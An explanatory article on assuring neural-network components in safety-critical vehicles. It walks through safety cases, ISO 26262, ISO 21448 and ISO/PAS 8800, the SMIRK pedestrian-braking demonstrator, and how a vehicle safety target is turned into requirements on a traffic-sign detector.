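# Assuring machine-learning components in safety-critical systems: evidence about the system and evidence about the model

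## What does it mean to assure a safety-critical system, and why do learned components resist the usual method?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people, such as a car's brakes, an aircraft's flight controls or a press that runs next to its operator. Safety assurance means showing that such a system is safe enough to use. Manufacturers now build neural networks into these systems, chiefly to interpret camera images and other sensor data. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. A training algorithm sets the weights from examples, instead of a programmer writing rules. Established assurance methods rely on written rules, so they work poorly for networks. Engineers and regulators therefore have to decide how much of the missing assurance can come from testing the complete car or aircraft, and how much must come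 from examining the network.

The argument usually takes the form of a safety case, also called an assurance argument. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry defines it as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. BSI's *safety case* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary for automated vehicles, uses "acceptably safe", which allows for some remaining risk. Both definitions tie the claim to a use and a place, so an argument that a car is safe on motorways does not show that it is safe in a school street. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces the practice to a series of disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Rail, nuclear, medical, aviation and defence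 organisations now use safety cases.

### A car that brakes for a pedestrian

Automatic emergency braking is a small enough function to follow from end to end. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, built a pedestrian-braking demonstrator called SMIRK in a driving simulator and published it with a full safety case for its learned part. When a person steps into the road, events run in this order:

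1. The radar detects an object ahead, tracks it and reports its distance and relative speed.
2. Ordinary code computes the time to collision, which is the distance divided by the closing speed. If the result is under four seconds, the code passes on the latest camera image.
3. A neural network, the pedestrian detector, takes the image and outputs a box around any pedestrian in it.
4. A second network, the anomaly detector, compresses the relevant part of the image and reconstructs it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unlike the training data, and SMIRK then rejects the detection.
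5. Hand-written rules apply a sanity check, for instance that pedestrians do not fly.
6. If the combined confidence passes a threshold, a brake module applies full braking.

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one picture. Here, the camera simply confirms what the radar found. A production car usually has more stages. A fusion module merges the detections from all sensors into one list of objects, a tracker follows each object from frame to frame and estimates where it is heading, and a planner chooses between braking, steering and carrying on. Any of these stages may contain a neural network, though the camera detector is the most common place for one.

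SMIRK's designers deliberately limited its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which they intend it to operate, to a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. The safety case covers only these conditions.

### Hazard, risk and integrity level

Assurance begins with a list of what could go wrong. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm that arises from malfunctioning behaviour (quoted in Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017, *An Analysis of ISO 26262*). It defines risk as the combination of the probability of that harm and its severity (reproduced in *ISO 26262 용어*, a Korean glossary page).

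Borg and colleagues identified two hazards for SMIRK. It might miss a pedestrian or brake hard for something that is not a pedestrian, which they call ghost braking. They rated a missed pedestrian as very severe, but the driver can still see the person and brake. Ghost braking can also kill, and they judged that the driver could not counteract it. A designer who thought only about missed pedestrians would make the detector as sensitive as possible, which would make ghost braking more likely.

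In both the car and aviation industries, ratings of this kind set how rigorous development must be. They are not measured failure rates. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes how analysts following ISO 26262 rate each hazardous event by severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability, then use those ratings to assign an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). The levels run from A to D, with D the strictest. For error handling, Salay and colleagues note that the standard highly recommends graceful degradation at level C and adds independent parallel redundancy at level D. Aviation grades software in the opposite direction, from A to E. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) explain that design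 assurance level (DAL) A corresponds to a catastrophic failure and level E to one with no effect on safety.

### The conventional method

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) uses a V-shaped model of development as its reference. On the left side, analysts set a safety goal for each hazard, and engineers break the goal into requirements for subsystems, then components, then software units. Each requirement inherits the integrity level of its goal. Programmers write the code at the bottom of the V. Testers then work up the right side, checking units, assembled components and finally the whole system against the requirements set at the same stage on the left.

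According to *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023), the aviation software standard DO-178 is based on traceability, the principle that every line of code traces to a requirement and every requirement to code. An assessor can then find out why any line exists and which code guards against any given hazard.

Tests need a measure of completeness as well. Dmitriev and colleagues describe two that the current version, DO-178C, requires. Requirements coverage shows whether each requirement has tests, and structural coverage shows which parts of the code the tests never exercised. Unexercised code may do something nobody asked for, or it may reveal a gap in the requirements or the tests.

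Suppose a programmer writes the rule "if the time to collision is below four seconds and the object is in the car's path, check the camera". One test in which both conditions are true runs every statement. Branch coverage, which counts the branches that a test run takes, also needs a case in which the rule does not fire. The most demanding measure in DO-178C, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests showing that each condition affects the outcome by itself. Three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the time condition false, and one with only the path condition false. If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", the second and third tests would expose the mistake.

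### Where the method fails for a network

The difficulty starts with the requirement, because a team can write "identify pedestrians" and trace it to a hazard but cannot refine it much further. Salay and colleagues, building on earlier work by Spanfelner and others, argue that recognising a pedestrian may be inherently unspecifiable, because rules can only partly define human categories of this kind, which also need examples. Some partial rules exist, such as their example that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, which a designer could use to filter out false detections. For everything else, the training set replaces the specification, and a training set is always incomplete. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe the same difficulty from the helicopter and avionics industry, saying that the intended behaviour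 emerges implicitly from training rather than from "shall" statements.

Borg and colleagues addressed this gap by setting requirements on the data and on average performance. Their images had to show pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres and from every angle the car's sensors could capture, and the detector could miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. Testers can check such requirements, and writing them down improves on training with whatever images are available. But meeting them does not establish what the network will do with any particular new image.

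Traceability also fails, because nobody can point to the weights that recognise a child as a programmer can point to the line that compares the time to collision with four seconds. SMIRK's detector is small by current standards, yet it has 191 layers and about 7.5 million parameters. Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to map weights to specific functions, and conclude that a network cannot meet DO-178C's traceability objectives. Salay and colleagues note that retraining can produce a different result even from the same data, which makes a fault hard to track down and an earlier safety assessment hard to reuse.

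Structural coverage also fails, because a network can reach full coverage with almost no testing. The code that runs a network consists mostly of loops that multiply and add, and it follows nearly the same path for every input. The network's quality depends on its weights, which structural coverage doesn't measure, so a network with random weights would score as well as a trained one. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a finding that a single randomly picked input achieved 100% code coverage, and Bezzecchi and colleagues also write that one test case is enough.

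Researchers tried to fix the measure by counting neurons, the network's basic units, instead of lines of code. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that a set of test inputs activates. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs came close to 100% on this measure too, and adds that corner-case behaviour still appeared after full coverage. According to *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024), higher neuron coverage does not necessarily give a better assessment of robustness, the ability to keep working when inputs vary.

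Some conventional methods still work for learned components. Salay and colleagues reviewed the 75 software techniques in ISO 26262 and found that those that treat a component as a black box, such as testing at boundary values, mostly carry over to neural networks. DO-178C also omits its objectives for low-level requirements at DAL D, the second-lowest integrity level. Dmitriev and colleagues show that a network can meet all the remaining objectives if training is complete before software development starts. The omitted objectives apply at level C and above, so the conventional method no longer works where failure would have more serious consequences. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviewed whether existing aviation standards suit machine learning. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it concluded that traditional methods are not sufficient on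 their own.

### Malfunction and functional insufficiency

Suppose a car like SMIRK's hits a pedestrian. The cause may be a malfunction, in which some part stopped working as designed, such as a memory fault that corrupted the weights or a camera cable that came loose. Or every part may have worked as built, but the detector gave no output because the person was carrying a large sheet of cardboard and looked like nothing in the training images. Engineers call the detector's inability to recognise such a person a functional insufficiency, and the circumstance that turns it into dangerous behaviour, here the cardboard, a triggering condition.

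ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, while a companion standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers insufficiencies in the specification of the vehicle's function or in the specification or performance of its electronic parts. Borg and colleagues point out that a system can satisfy the rules on malfunctions and still be hazardous because it perceives its surroundings poorly. Most of what worries engineers about a trained network is an insufficiency of this kind. Insufficiencies also need different remedies from malfunctions. Running the same network on two computers protects against a broken chip, but both copies will miss the man with the cardboard because they perceive the scene in the same way.

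Drivers can also create a hazard when nothing has malfunctioned. Salay and colleagues describe drivers who come to believe that an assistance system is more capable than it is and stop watching the road. In 2017 the researchers recommended that ISO 26262 widen its definition of a hazard to include such cases.

### Evidence about the model and evidence about the system

Model-level evidence concerns the trained network alone, while system-level evidence comes from the behaviour of the complete system in its environment. SMIRK's developers collected both while following AMLAS, a University of York framework for building safety cases around learned components. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) reports that, under AMLAS, safety arguments are meaningful only when grounded in the broader system and its operational context.

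The main model-level figure for a detector is recall, the share of the pedestrians present that it finds. Borg and colleagues kept back a set of images that had played no part in training, made with pedestrian figures that the network had never seen. Within 80 metres the detector found the pedestrian in 151,976 images and missed it in 210, so

recall = 151,976 / (151,976 + 210) = 0.9986,

or about one miss in 725 images. The average hides an uneven distribution. Among the 1,031 images in which the edge of the frame cut into the pedestrian's outline, the detector missed 165, or 16%. The scoring rule also differs from what matters on the road. A detection counted as correct only if the predicted box and the true box overlapped by at least half of their combined area. Borg and colleagues show examples with less overlap that scored as false detections, although braking would have been the right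 response.

For system-level evidence, the SMIRK team ran closed-loop tests, in which the car's braking changes what its sensors pick up next. They selected 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 combinations of distance, speed, direction and appearance, each of which would have ended in a collision without emergency braking. SMIRK recognised the pedestrian at the first opportunity and braked in all 25, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. This 8% collision rate does not apply to real traffic, because the team chose the scenarios for variety and not for how often they occur.

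In the worse collision, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second. The car was still moving at 15.99 metres per second when it hit. A rough calculation suggests that late recognition by the network cannot explain this. The calculation assumes that the pedestrian runs at 3 metres per second, the speed of the fast pedestrians in these tests, and that the car brakes from the first instant at 8 metres per second squared, a plausible figure for dry asphalt. The gap in metres after *t* seconds is then 20 − 19*t* + 4*t*², which reaches zero after about 1.6 seconds, when the car has slowed to roughly 3.4 metres per second. A collision was therefore close to unavoidable, but it could have been much slower. The test log shows no delay between the radar's warning and the brake command, so the time must have been lost either before the warning or after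 the command. Recall on stored images cannot reveal this lost time, because braking does not change the images. In all 25 closed-loop runs the detector worked at once, so those runs give no information about what the car does when the detector misses a pedestrian.

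## What do the road-vehicle standards require of a learned perception component?

Three ISO documents apply to a network like SMIRK's pedestrian detector in a production car. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, known as SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), covers functional insufficiencies. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts both to elements that contain a trained model. Together they require the manufacturer to derive the network's task from the hazards of the whole vehicle, search for conditions in which the network fails, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. None of them sets a limit on how often a pedestrian detector may miss a pedestrian.

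Emergency braking that relies on a camera needs all three standards, but some functions need only two. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, examined a network that estimates how much charge is left in a car's battery. A wrong estimate can lead to overcharging and, in extreme cases, to a runaway rise in temperature. The estimator uses no camera, radar or lidar, so they applied ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 but not ISO 21448.

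### ISO 26262: malfunctions

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the table that analysts use to turn ratings for severity, exposure and controllability into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). Severity runs from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that the victim may not survive), exposure from E1 (very low probability) to E4 (high probability), and controllability from C1 (simple to control) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). The sum of the three numbers determines the level. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives ASIL C, 8 gives ASIL B and 7 gives ASIL A. Any lower sum is rated QM (quality management), which means that ordinary quality control is enough.

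For a camera detector, the level determines how rigorously engineers must develop the processor, the memory and the program that run the network. For example, they must show that the car detects memory faults that corrupt the network's weights.

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm give an example of how much these ratings can leave out. A driver-assistance feature allows hands-off driving on motorways, and a perception module decides whether the car is on one. Suppose the module mistakes an ordinary road beside a motorway for the motorway itself. The car offers hands-off driving, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits another vehicle. They rated this event S2, E2 and C2, which adds up to 6 and gives QM. They also recorded it as not relevant to safety, reasoning that the driver is responsible for using the feature in the right place.

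Under ISO 21448, the same event needs a further assessment of residual risk because its severity and controllability ratings are both above zero. Exposure does not affect that decision, so analysts cannot dismiss a situation at this stage because it is rare. Abbaspour and colleagues wrote the paper because some developers take a QM rating to mean that a component cannot be dangerous.

### ISO 21448: hazards without a fault

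ISO 21448 applies where safety depends on sensors and processing algorithms correctly interpreting the surroundings, including in emergency braking and at every level of driving automation. To illustrate its method, suppose a car follows a lorry along a wet road, and a pedestrian steps out behind the spray from the lorry's wheels. The camera and processor work as designed, but the spray blurs the pedestrian's outline and the detector misses them.

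Analysts begin by looking for triggering conditions. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) lists system-level safety analysis, component failure analysis, fault trees and simulation as ways to find them. An analyst can start from the hazard, a missed pedestrian, and ask what might hide a person from the camera, or start from a known weakness of the detector, such as poor performance on low-contrast images, and ask what weather produces such images. Both approaches should identify spray. Combinations are harder to find. Hodge and colleagues point out that an obstacle in a given place may cause a hazard only when other obstacles stand in particular places. Similarly, spray may cause a hazard only when there is a low sun behind it.

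The analysts then sort scenarios into four areas by whether the developers know about the scenario and whether the car behaves dangerously in it.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: light spray, in which tests show that the car brakes in time | Area 2: dense spray, in which tests show that it does not |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: untried situations that the car would handle safely | Area 3: untried situations that would end in a collision, perhaps spray lit from behind |

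The sorting depends on how the car behaves, so a network can fail in a scenario that counts as safe. If the radar tracks the pedestrian through the spray and the car brakes on the radar signal alone, dense spray belongs in area 1 even though the detector missed the person. A later change to the radar software could move the same scenario into area 2 even if the network stayed the same.

The aim is to shrink the two hazardous areas. For area 2, testers vary the density of the spray to find the point at which the car no longer brakes in time. Hodge and colleagues describe such boundary tests as the focus of verification under ISO 21448. Engineers can then add images of spray to the training data, add a sensor, or prevent the system from operating above a certain speed in heavy rain. If the car brakes in time in new tests, the scenario moves to area 1.

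Nobody can write a test for a scenario that nobody has thought of, so validation for area 3 uses simulation, randomised scenarios and long test drives to find unknown hazards. Each hazard found moves to area 2, where engineers can work on it. A team that searches well will therefore see its list of known hazards grow for a while, although the car has not become more dangerous.

Some risk always remains, and the manufacturer has to argue that it is acceptable. Abbaspour and colleagues name four principles for the argument:

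- GAMAB, from a French phrase meaning "globally at least as good", compares the new system with the one it replaces.
- Positive risk balance requires the safety benefits to outweigh any new risks.
- ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", requires further reductions until the cost would far exceed the safety gained.
- Minimal endogenous mortality compares the added risk with the lowest natural death rate of any age group.

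A system can meet one criterion and fail another. A braking system that prevents ten collisions for every one it causes passes on risk balance, but under ALARP the manufacturer would still have to prevent that one collision if a cheap fix existed. Once the manufacturer has chosen a criterion for the vehicle, engineers divide it into measurable targets for classes of scenario, such as pedestrians in heavy rain.

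### The layers of ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification (PAS), a type of ISO document that needs less agreement than a full international standard. It applies to series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It covers AI that performs a function and AI that serves as a safety mechanism, so in SMIRK it would apply to both the pedestrian detector and the anomaly detector. It deals mainly with machine learning, but ISO says it does not go into the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks.

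The specification divides a vehicle function into layers. Skoglund and colleagues explain which document governs each layer, and the table below applies their account to a car like SMIRK's.

| Layer | In the braking example | Main document |
|---|---|---|
| Encompassing system | The whole braking function, with radar, camera, networks, rules and brakes | ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 |
| AI system | The part that takes in a camera image and reports pedestrians | ISO/PAS 8800 |
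| AI component | One piece of that part, such as the code that resizes the image, or a trained network | ISO 26262 for ordinary code, ISO/PAS 8800 for a trained model |
| AI model | The trained detector, with its weights and settings | ISO/PAS 8800 |

Because of this division, engineers don't have to treat the ordinary code around a network as if it were a network too. A mistake in the resizing code is an ordinary software bug that the conventional method can deal with. Ordinary code can also protect the model. In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a guide to the specification written for the British standards body BSI, Richard Hawkins of the University of York describes pre-processing code that rejects images that are too dark or too noisy (Hawkins, 2025). A rejected image can then trigger a fallback in the encompassing system. In the spray example,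 the car might slow down when it cannot get a usable image.

### From root cause to vehicle hazard

ISO 21448 asks which conditions expose a weakness. ISO/PAS 8800 adds a causal model of how the weakness got into the AI system in the first place. It includes classes of root cause, and a classification of errors by their impact on safety. For the pedestrian behind the spray, the chain might run as follows:

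1. The people who collected the training images drove mostly in dry weather. This is the root cause.
2. Training therefore produces a model that recognises pedestrians poorly in low-contrast images, which is a functional insufficiency.
3. The lorry throws up spray, the triggering condition.
4. The model outputs no box around the pedestrian. This is an AI error.
5. The error persists over several frames, so the AI system reports a clear road.
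6. The planner receives no object to avoid, and the car drives on towards the pedestrian.

Engineers can break the chain at more than one point, by collecting better data, rejecting unusable images, or giving the planner a radar track to act on. A tracker that keeps the pedestrian on record for half a second after the last detection would make a single missed frame harmless, but it would not help with a pedestrian who was never detected.

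The chain also determines which requirements the AI team may write. According to Hawkins, each refined requirement must trace either to a vehicle-level safety requirement, an assumption or a critical scenario, or to a root cause, an influencing factor or a triggering condition. "Find pedestrians within 50 metres" would be a requirement of the first kind, and "include images with spray in the training data" would be one of the second.

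For a neural network, the early links are hard to establish because engineers cannot trace an error to particular weights. An engineer who suspects that the training data lacked spray can add images with spray, retrain the network and see whether the misses become rarer. Fewer misses would be good evidence for the suspected cause, but retraining can also change the network's behaviour on other images, so the team has to repeat its earlier tests.

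### The life cycle and the assurance argument

Work under ISO/PAS 8800 starts when the vehicle engineers hand over safety requirements and a description of the inputs the AI system will receive. The AI team refines both. It must justify its choice of AI technology, define measures against errors and argue that those measures are effective. It must also examine the differences between the development computer and the one in the car. Engineers often compress a network to run it on the car's computer, and the compressed version may give slightly different outputs.

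Datasets have their own life cycle, from requirements through collection and checking to maintenance. Hawkins reports that the team must look for gaps in the data that could lead to a breach of a safety requirement, and be able to trace each dataset requirement to a requirement on the AI system. In the guide's example of a traffic-sign detector, the dataset had too few images of heavy rain, and synthetic images made up the shortfall.

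Verification then checks the AI system against its own requirements. Testers check the components they can test alone, with a pass or fail criterion for each component test, and also test the integrated AI system. Validation checks whether the AI system, working inside the encompassing system, achieves what the vehicle engineers originally asked for. SMIRK shows why both are needed. Its detector did well on stored images, but the car still hit two pedestrians in the closed-loop tests.

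After the car goes on sale, the manufacturer collects field data, looks for new risks and repeatedly re-evaluates its argument. Abbaspour and colleagues add that the manufacturer must re-approve a modified AI system before putting it back into use. A detector retrained on images of spray would count as modified, even if its architecture and code were unchanged.

The evidence from each phase goes into an assurance argument for the AI system. Hawkins builds one in fragments. The first covers the safety requirements from the vehicle level, and later ones cover the translation of those requirements into performance and robustness targets, as well as the data and the choice of model. An annex to the specification contains an example argument. In the August 2024 draft, ISO included "assurance claim points" in this annex, where developers give a separate reason for trusting an assumption, an inference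 or a piece of evidence. For instance, a team might offer a good test score on synthetic spray as evidence that a detector works on wet roads. The claim point would then give the reasons for believing that synthetic spray affects the detector as real spray does.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 leaves to others

The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 places hazard and risk analysis out of scope, leaving it to be done at the vehicle level under ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or a more specific standard. It also states that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" for reaching an acceptably low residual risk, because AI has too many uses in vehicles and the technology changes too quickly. The document instead offers principles for each project to use in building its own argument.

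ISO/PAS 8800 leaves out hazard analysis, which makes sense because a network has no hazards of its own. Failing to detect a person is dangerous in a moving car but harmless in a system that counts museum visitors. The omission does mean that the AI team depends on work done elsewhere. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) notes that the specification assumes the safety analyses and system-level requirements are already complete. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) makes a sharper criticism. The specification also assumes that engineers have translated the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates or similar figures for the AI component. According to the framework, they cannot take this for granted at Level 3, where the car drives itself under certain conditions and the driver may stop watching the road until the car asks for help. If so, the method depends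 on figures that nobody yet knows how to obtain.

The AI team must also report back to the developers of the encompassing system. According to Hawkins, it must identify and report cases where the AI system does not fully conform to its safety requirements, or meets them for only part of its range of inputs. The team also has to supply a list of known insufficiencies and the inputs they affect. A useful entry would give the density of spray above which the detector starts to miss pedestrians, rather than just "reduced performance in bad weather".

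According to Skoglund and colleagues, an AI system may fall short because suitable training data is hard to find, the model does not generalise to new conditions, or there is too little evidence to show that it complies. The vehicle engineers can respond by restricting the conditions of use, adding a different kind of sensor or adding redundancy, and ISO 26262 has rules for splitting an integrity level between independent channels. They may also revise the requirement itself. A network that misses its target can therefore still go into a car, provided the rest of the system compensates.

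This arrangement is reasonable, but the AI team can report only the insufficiencies it knows about, and a team that tests less will have fewer to report. The vehicle engineers then have less reason to add protection. A short list may result from a good detector or a poor search for insufficiencies, and the engineers cannot tell which without seeing how the team searched.

Much else in ISO/PAS 8800 depends on judgement. In Hawkins's restatement, the measures against AI errors must be "sufficient", the test cases must "adequately" verify the requirements, and the developers must justify that their refined requirements are "reasonable". The manufacturer decides what these words mean for its own product and defends the decision in the assurance argument. An assessor can reject a weak defence, but the document gives no figure to judge it against. A certificate of conformity therefore does not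 mean that a network has reached a common level of performance.

### The dispute over thresholds

There are reasons for flexibility beyond the variety of uses that ISO mentions. The right threshold for a detector depends on the system around it. A detector that misses one pedestrian in twenty may be acceptable in a car that can also brake on radar alone, but unacceptable in one with only a camera. A single threshold would be too strict for the first car or too lax for the second. It would also give manufacturers a reason to tune their networks to the official test, and a good score on that test would not guarantee good performance in road spray.

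Hodge and colleagues object that the specification states what a manufacturer must achieve but does not explain how to verify it, quantify it or trace the results. The gap is larger for language models, which some developers want to use in vehicles. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines the hazard of delayed steering in a vehicle that contains such a model, and finds that the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 are incomplete. One problem it considers is value alignment, or whether a model pursues what people actually want. ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on this problem.

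The example requirements that Abbaspour and colleagues wrote for the hands-off driving feature show what happens when developers have to choose their own numbers. They offered them as a proof of concept, so it would be unfair to treat them as a finished specification, but the difficulties are instructive. One requirement asks the perception module to judge correctly, at least 99% of the time, whether the car is inside its permitted driving area. The same requirement allows no more than one false judgement in ten hours. Another has the module compute its confidence at least five times a second. If each of those computations counts as one judgement, ten hours contain

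5 × 3,600 × 10 = 180,000 judgements.

An accuracy of 99% would allow 1,800 of them to be wrong, while the other half of the requirement allows one. The two limits could be consistent if errors came in long unbroken runs and each run counted as one error, but the developers would then need a rule for counting runs. An assessor would need to know what counts as a judgement to apply either number.

Linking the module's requirement to the vehicle's safety target needs a further assumption. Abbaspour and colleagues suggest a target of at most one undesired event per million kilometres, where an event might be a collision or an unsafe departure from the permitted area. At 100 km/h, the module's allowance of one false judgement in ten hours equals one per 1,000 kilometres, so the car meets its target only if at most one false judgement in a thousand leads to an undesired event. That may well be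 true, because many false judgements will be brief or harmless and an attentive driver may correct others, but showing it requires more than tests of the module alone. Abbaspour and colleagues propose measuring the risk over many test scenarios and tightening the requirements if the risk is too high, for instance by raising the confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85.

The complaint that the standards lack methods therefore seems stronger than the complaint that they lack thresholds. ISO could hardly set one miss rate for every car, but it could prescribe how to count errors, how much statistical confidence a result needs and how to connect a component's error rate to the risk of the vehicle. Manufacturers would still choose different numbers, but an assessor could compare them.

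### ISO/TS 5083 and the work on quantitative indicators

ISO/TS 5083 is a technical specification for automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task under at least some conditions. ISO published it in 2025, after ISO/PAS 8800 appeared in December 2024. It covers the whole driving system, and ISO/PAS 8800 refers hazard analysis to it, among other documents. Its Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. Simkin (2023), in *AI and Functional Safety*, gives the annex's title as "Safety and cybersecurity for AI".

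The draft of ISO/TS 5083 included metrics and a method of validating a system by computing collision rates. Both appear under the heading "Example solution", separately from the requirements and recommendations, so they do not set a limit that every vehicle must meet. A collision rate also describes the complete vehicle, so it does not show how much of the risk comes from the pedestrian detector.

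In September 2026 China announced an international project meant to go further than the current international standards. According to *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), a German-language report from the state broadcaster CRI, Chinese and American experts lead it jointly, with participants from Germany, France, Japan and elsewhere. The report describes the current standards as general principles that lack detailed rules for automated driving. Li Bo, a senior researcher at China's automotive standards institute, said the project mainly aims to establish quantitative indicators for AI safety, along with risk controls that run from safety analysis to monitoring in operation.

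Li limits the failure rate in automated driving to one incident per 10,000 operating hours, an allowance that engineers must divide among the AI subsystems in different scenarios. At 100 km/h, 10,000 hours correspond to a million kilometres, which happens to match the example target of Abbaspour and colleagues. At a city average of 30 km/h, the limit would allow one incident every 300,000 kilometres. How strict it is depends mainly on what counts as an incident. An unnecessary request for the driver to take over every 10,000 hours would trouble few people, but fatal collisions at that rate would be far too frequent. Dividing the allowance among subsystems raises the same difficulty as before, because a detector's miss matters only when the rest of the car fails to compensate for it.

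The work is at an early stage. ISO lists ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision, and on 7 October 2026 it registered two parts of a new ISO 8800 series as projects for full international standards. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will contain definitions and concepts. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will contain general requirements for any AI technology, and it leaves more detailed requirements, such as those for machine learning, to later parts. The Chinese announcement gave no project number, so it is unclear whether it refers to this series.

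The same ISO working group began two technical reports on 2 June 2026. DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026), an entry in the German standards body's list of projects, describes the one closest to the critics' demand. DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026) describes the other, which covers worked applications. ISO technical reports contain no requirements, so manufacturers would not have to use the metrics even if the report on them is finished. Each manufacturer still has to work out and justify its own figure for the pedestrian detector.

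## How is a safety target for a vehicle turned into a requirement on a neural network?

The BSI guide by Hawkins derives such a requirement step by step, using the example of a self-driving car that must obey stop signs on British roads. A neural network draws a box around each traffic sign in a camera image and classifies the sign by type. Other software combines the results from successive images into a record of nearby signs and determines when to brake.

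| Level | Requirement in the stop-sign example |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | At most a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles |
| Single sign | A maximum probability of missing any one stop sign |
| Camera frame | Correct detection in 95% of frames in which a stop sign on the car's path is within 80 metres; a limit on false detections; position correct to within 1.2 metres |
| Network | Mean average precision of at least 0.90 over stated weather, lighting and sign conditions |
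| Data | Images that suit the car's camera and UK roads, with accurate boxes, balanced sign types and all the stated conditions |

The derivation works only if meeting the requirement in each row ensures that the car meets the requirement in the row above. Simple calculations show that this is not true for several rows.

### From missed signs to missed frames

Hawkins does not specify how many misses are permitted. Suppose the car passes 100 stop signs every 1,000 miles and the analysts permit one missed sign every 10,000 miles. The car passes 1,000 signs in that distance, so it may miss one sign in 1,000.

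The camera captures each sign in many frames, so the detector has many chances to detect it. According to Hawkins, the system architect decides how many detections the car needs before it acts, and uses the car's speed and brakes to work out the distance from the sign at which it must start to respond. Hawkins arrives at a requirement to detect the sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, but doesn't show the arithmetic.

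A car at 50 km/h travels 13.9 metres per second. Braking gently, at 3 metres per second squared, it needs 13.9² / (2 × 3) ≈ 32 metres to stop. If it recognises the sign by the time it is 40 metres away, it has about half a second to spare. At 20 frames a second, the camera takes

(80 − 40) / 13.9 × 20 ≈ 58 frames

between 80 and 40 metres. If the detector misses 5% of frames and each miss is independent of the others, the probability of missing all 58 is 0.05⁵⁸, or about 3.5 × 10⁻⁷⁶. In practice this would never happen.

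Now suppose that another detector recognises 19 signs out of 20 in every frame in which they appear, but never recognises the twentieth, which is faded or half hidden by a branch. This detector also succeeds in 95% of frames, but the car misses one sign in 20, which is 50 times the permitted rate. Both detectors meet the 95% requirement, so the requirement does not determine how many signs the car will miss.

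Real detectors fall between these extremes. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) treats a car's approach to an object as a series of opportunities to measure the distance to it, with errors in neighbouring measurements likely to be correlated. SMIRK's pedestrian detector has a miss rate of 0.14% within 80 metres. If its misses were independent, about 0.002% of five-frame sequences would contain two or more. Borg and colleagues found that 0.13% did, about 70 times as many.

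A frame average also depends on how long the car stays near each sign. Suppose engineers test the detector on video from a car whose human driver queues at a stop sign. The detector misses the sign in all 58 frames between 80 and 40 metres and detects it in every later frame. Its average still reaches 95% if the car spends 55 seconds within 40 metres of the sign. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012), in *Man vs. Computer*, dealt with a similar imbalance when they compiled a set of German traffic-sign images. Slow traffic produces many nearly identical images of stop signs, so they kept 30 images of each physical sign, however long the car had taken to pass it.

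A requirement per sign would avoid both problems. For example, for 999 signs in 1,000, the detector might have to correctly detect the sign enough times before the car comes within 40 metres of it.

### False detections and position

The limit on false detections applies where there is no stop sign. Hawkins's wording is ambiguous, but it probably means that the detector must correctly report no stop sign in more than 99% of frames without one. At 20 frames a second, an hour without stop signs contains 72,000 frames, so the detector could falsely report a sign in up to 720 of them. If these errors occur in isolated frames, the software can ignore them by waiting for several detections in a row.

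False detections can also persist. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an object tracker that reported a non-existent object about 20 metres ahead for 19 seconds. At 20 frames a second, a false stop sign that lasted as long would appear in 380 frames. A car could detect such a sign almost twice an hour and remain within the limit, although each one might make it brake in front of following traffic.

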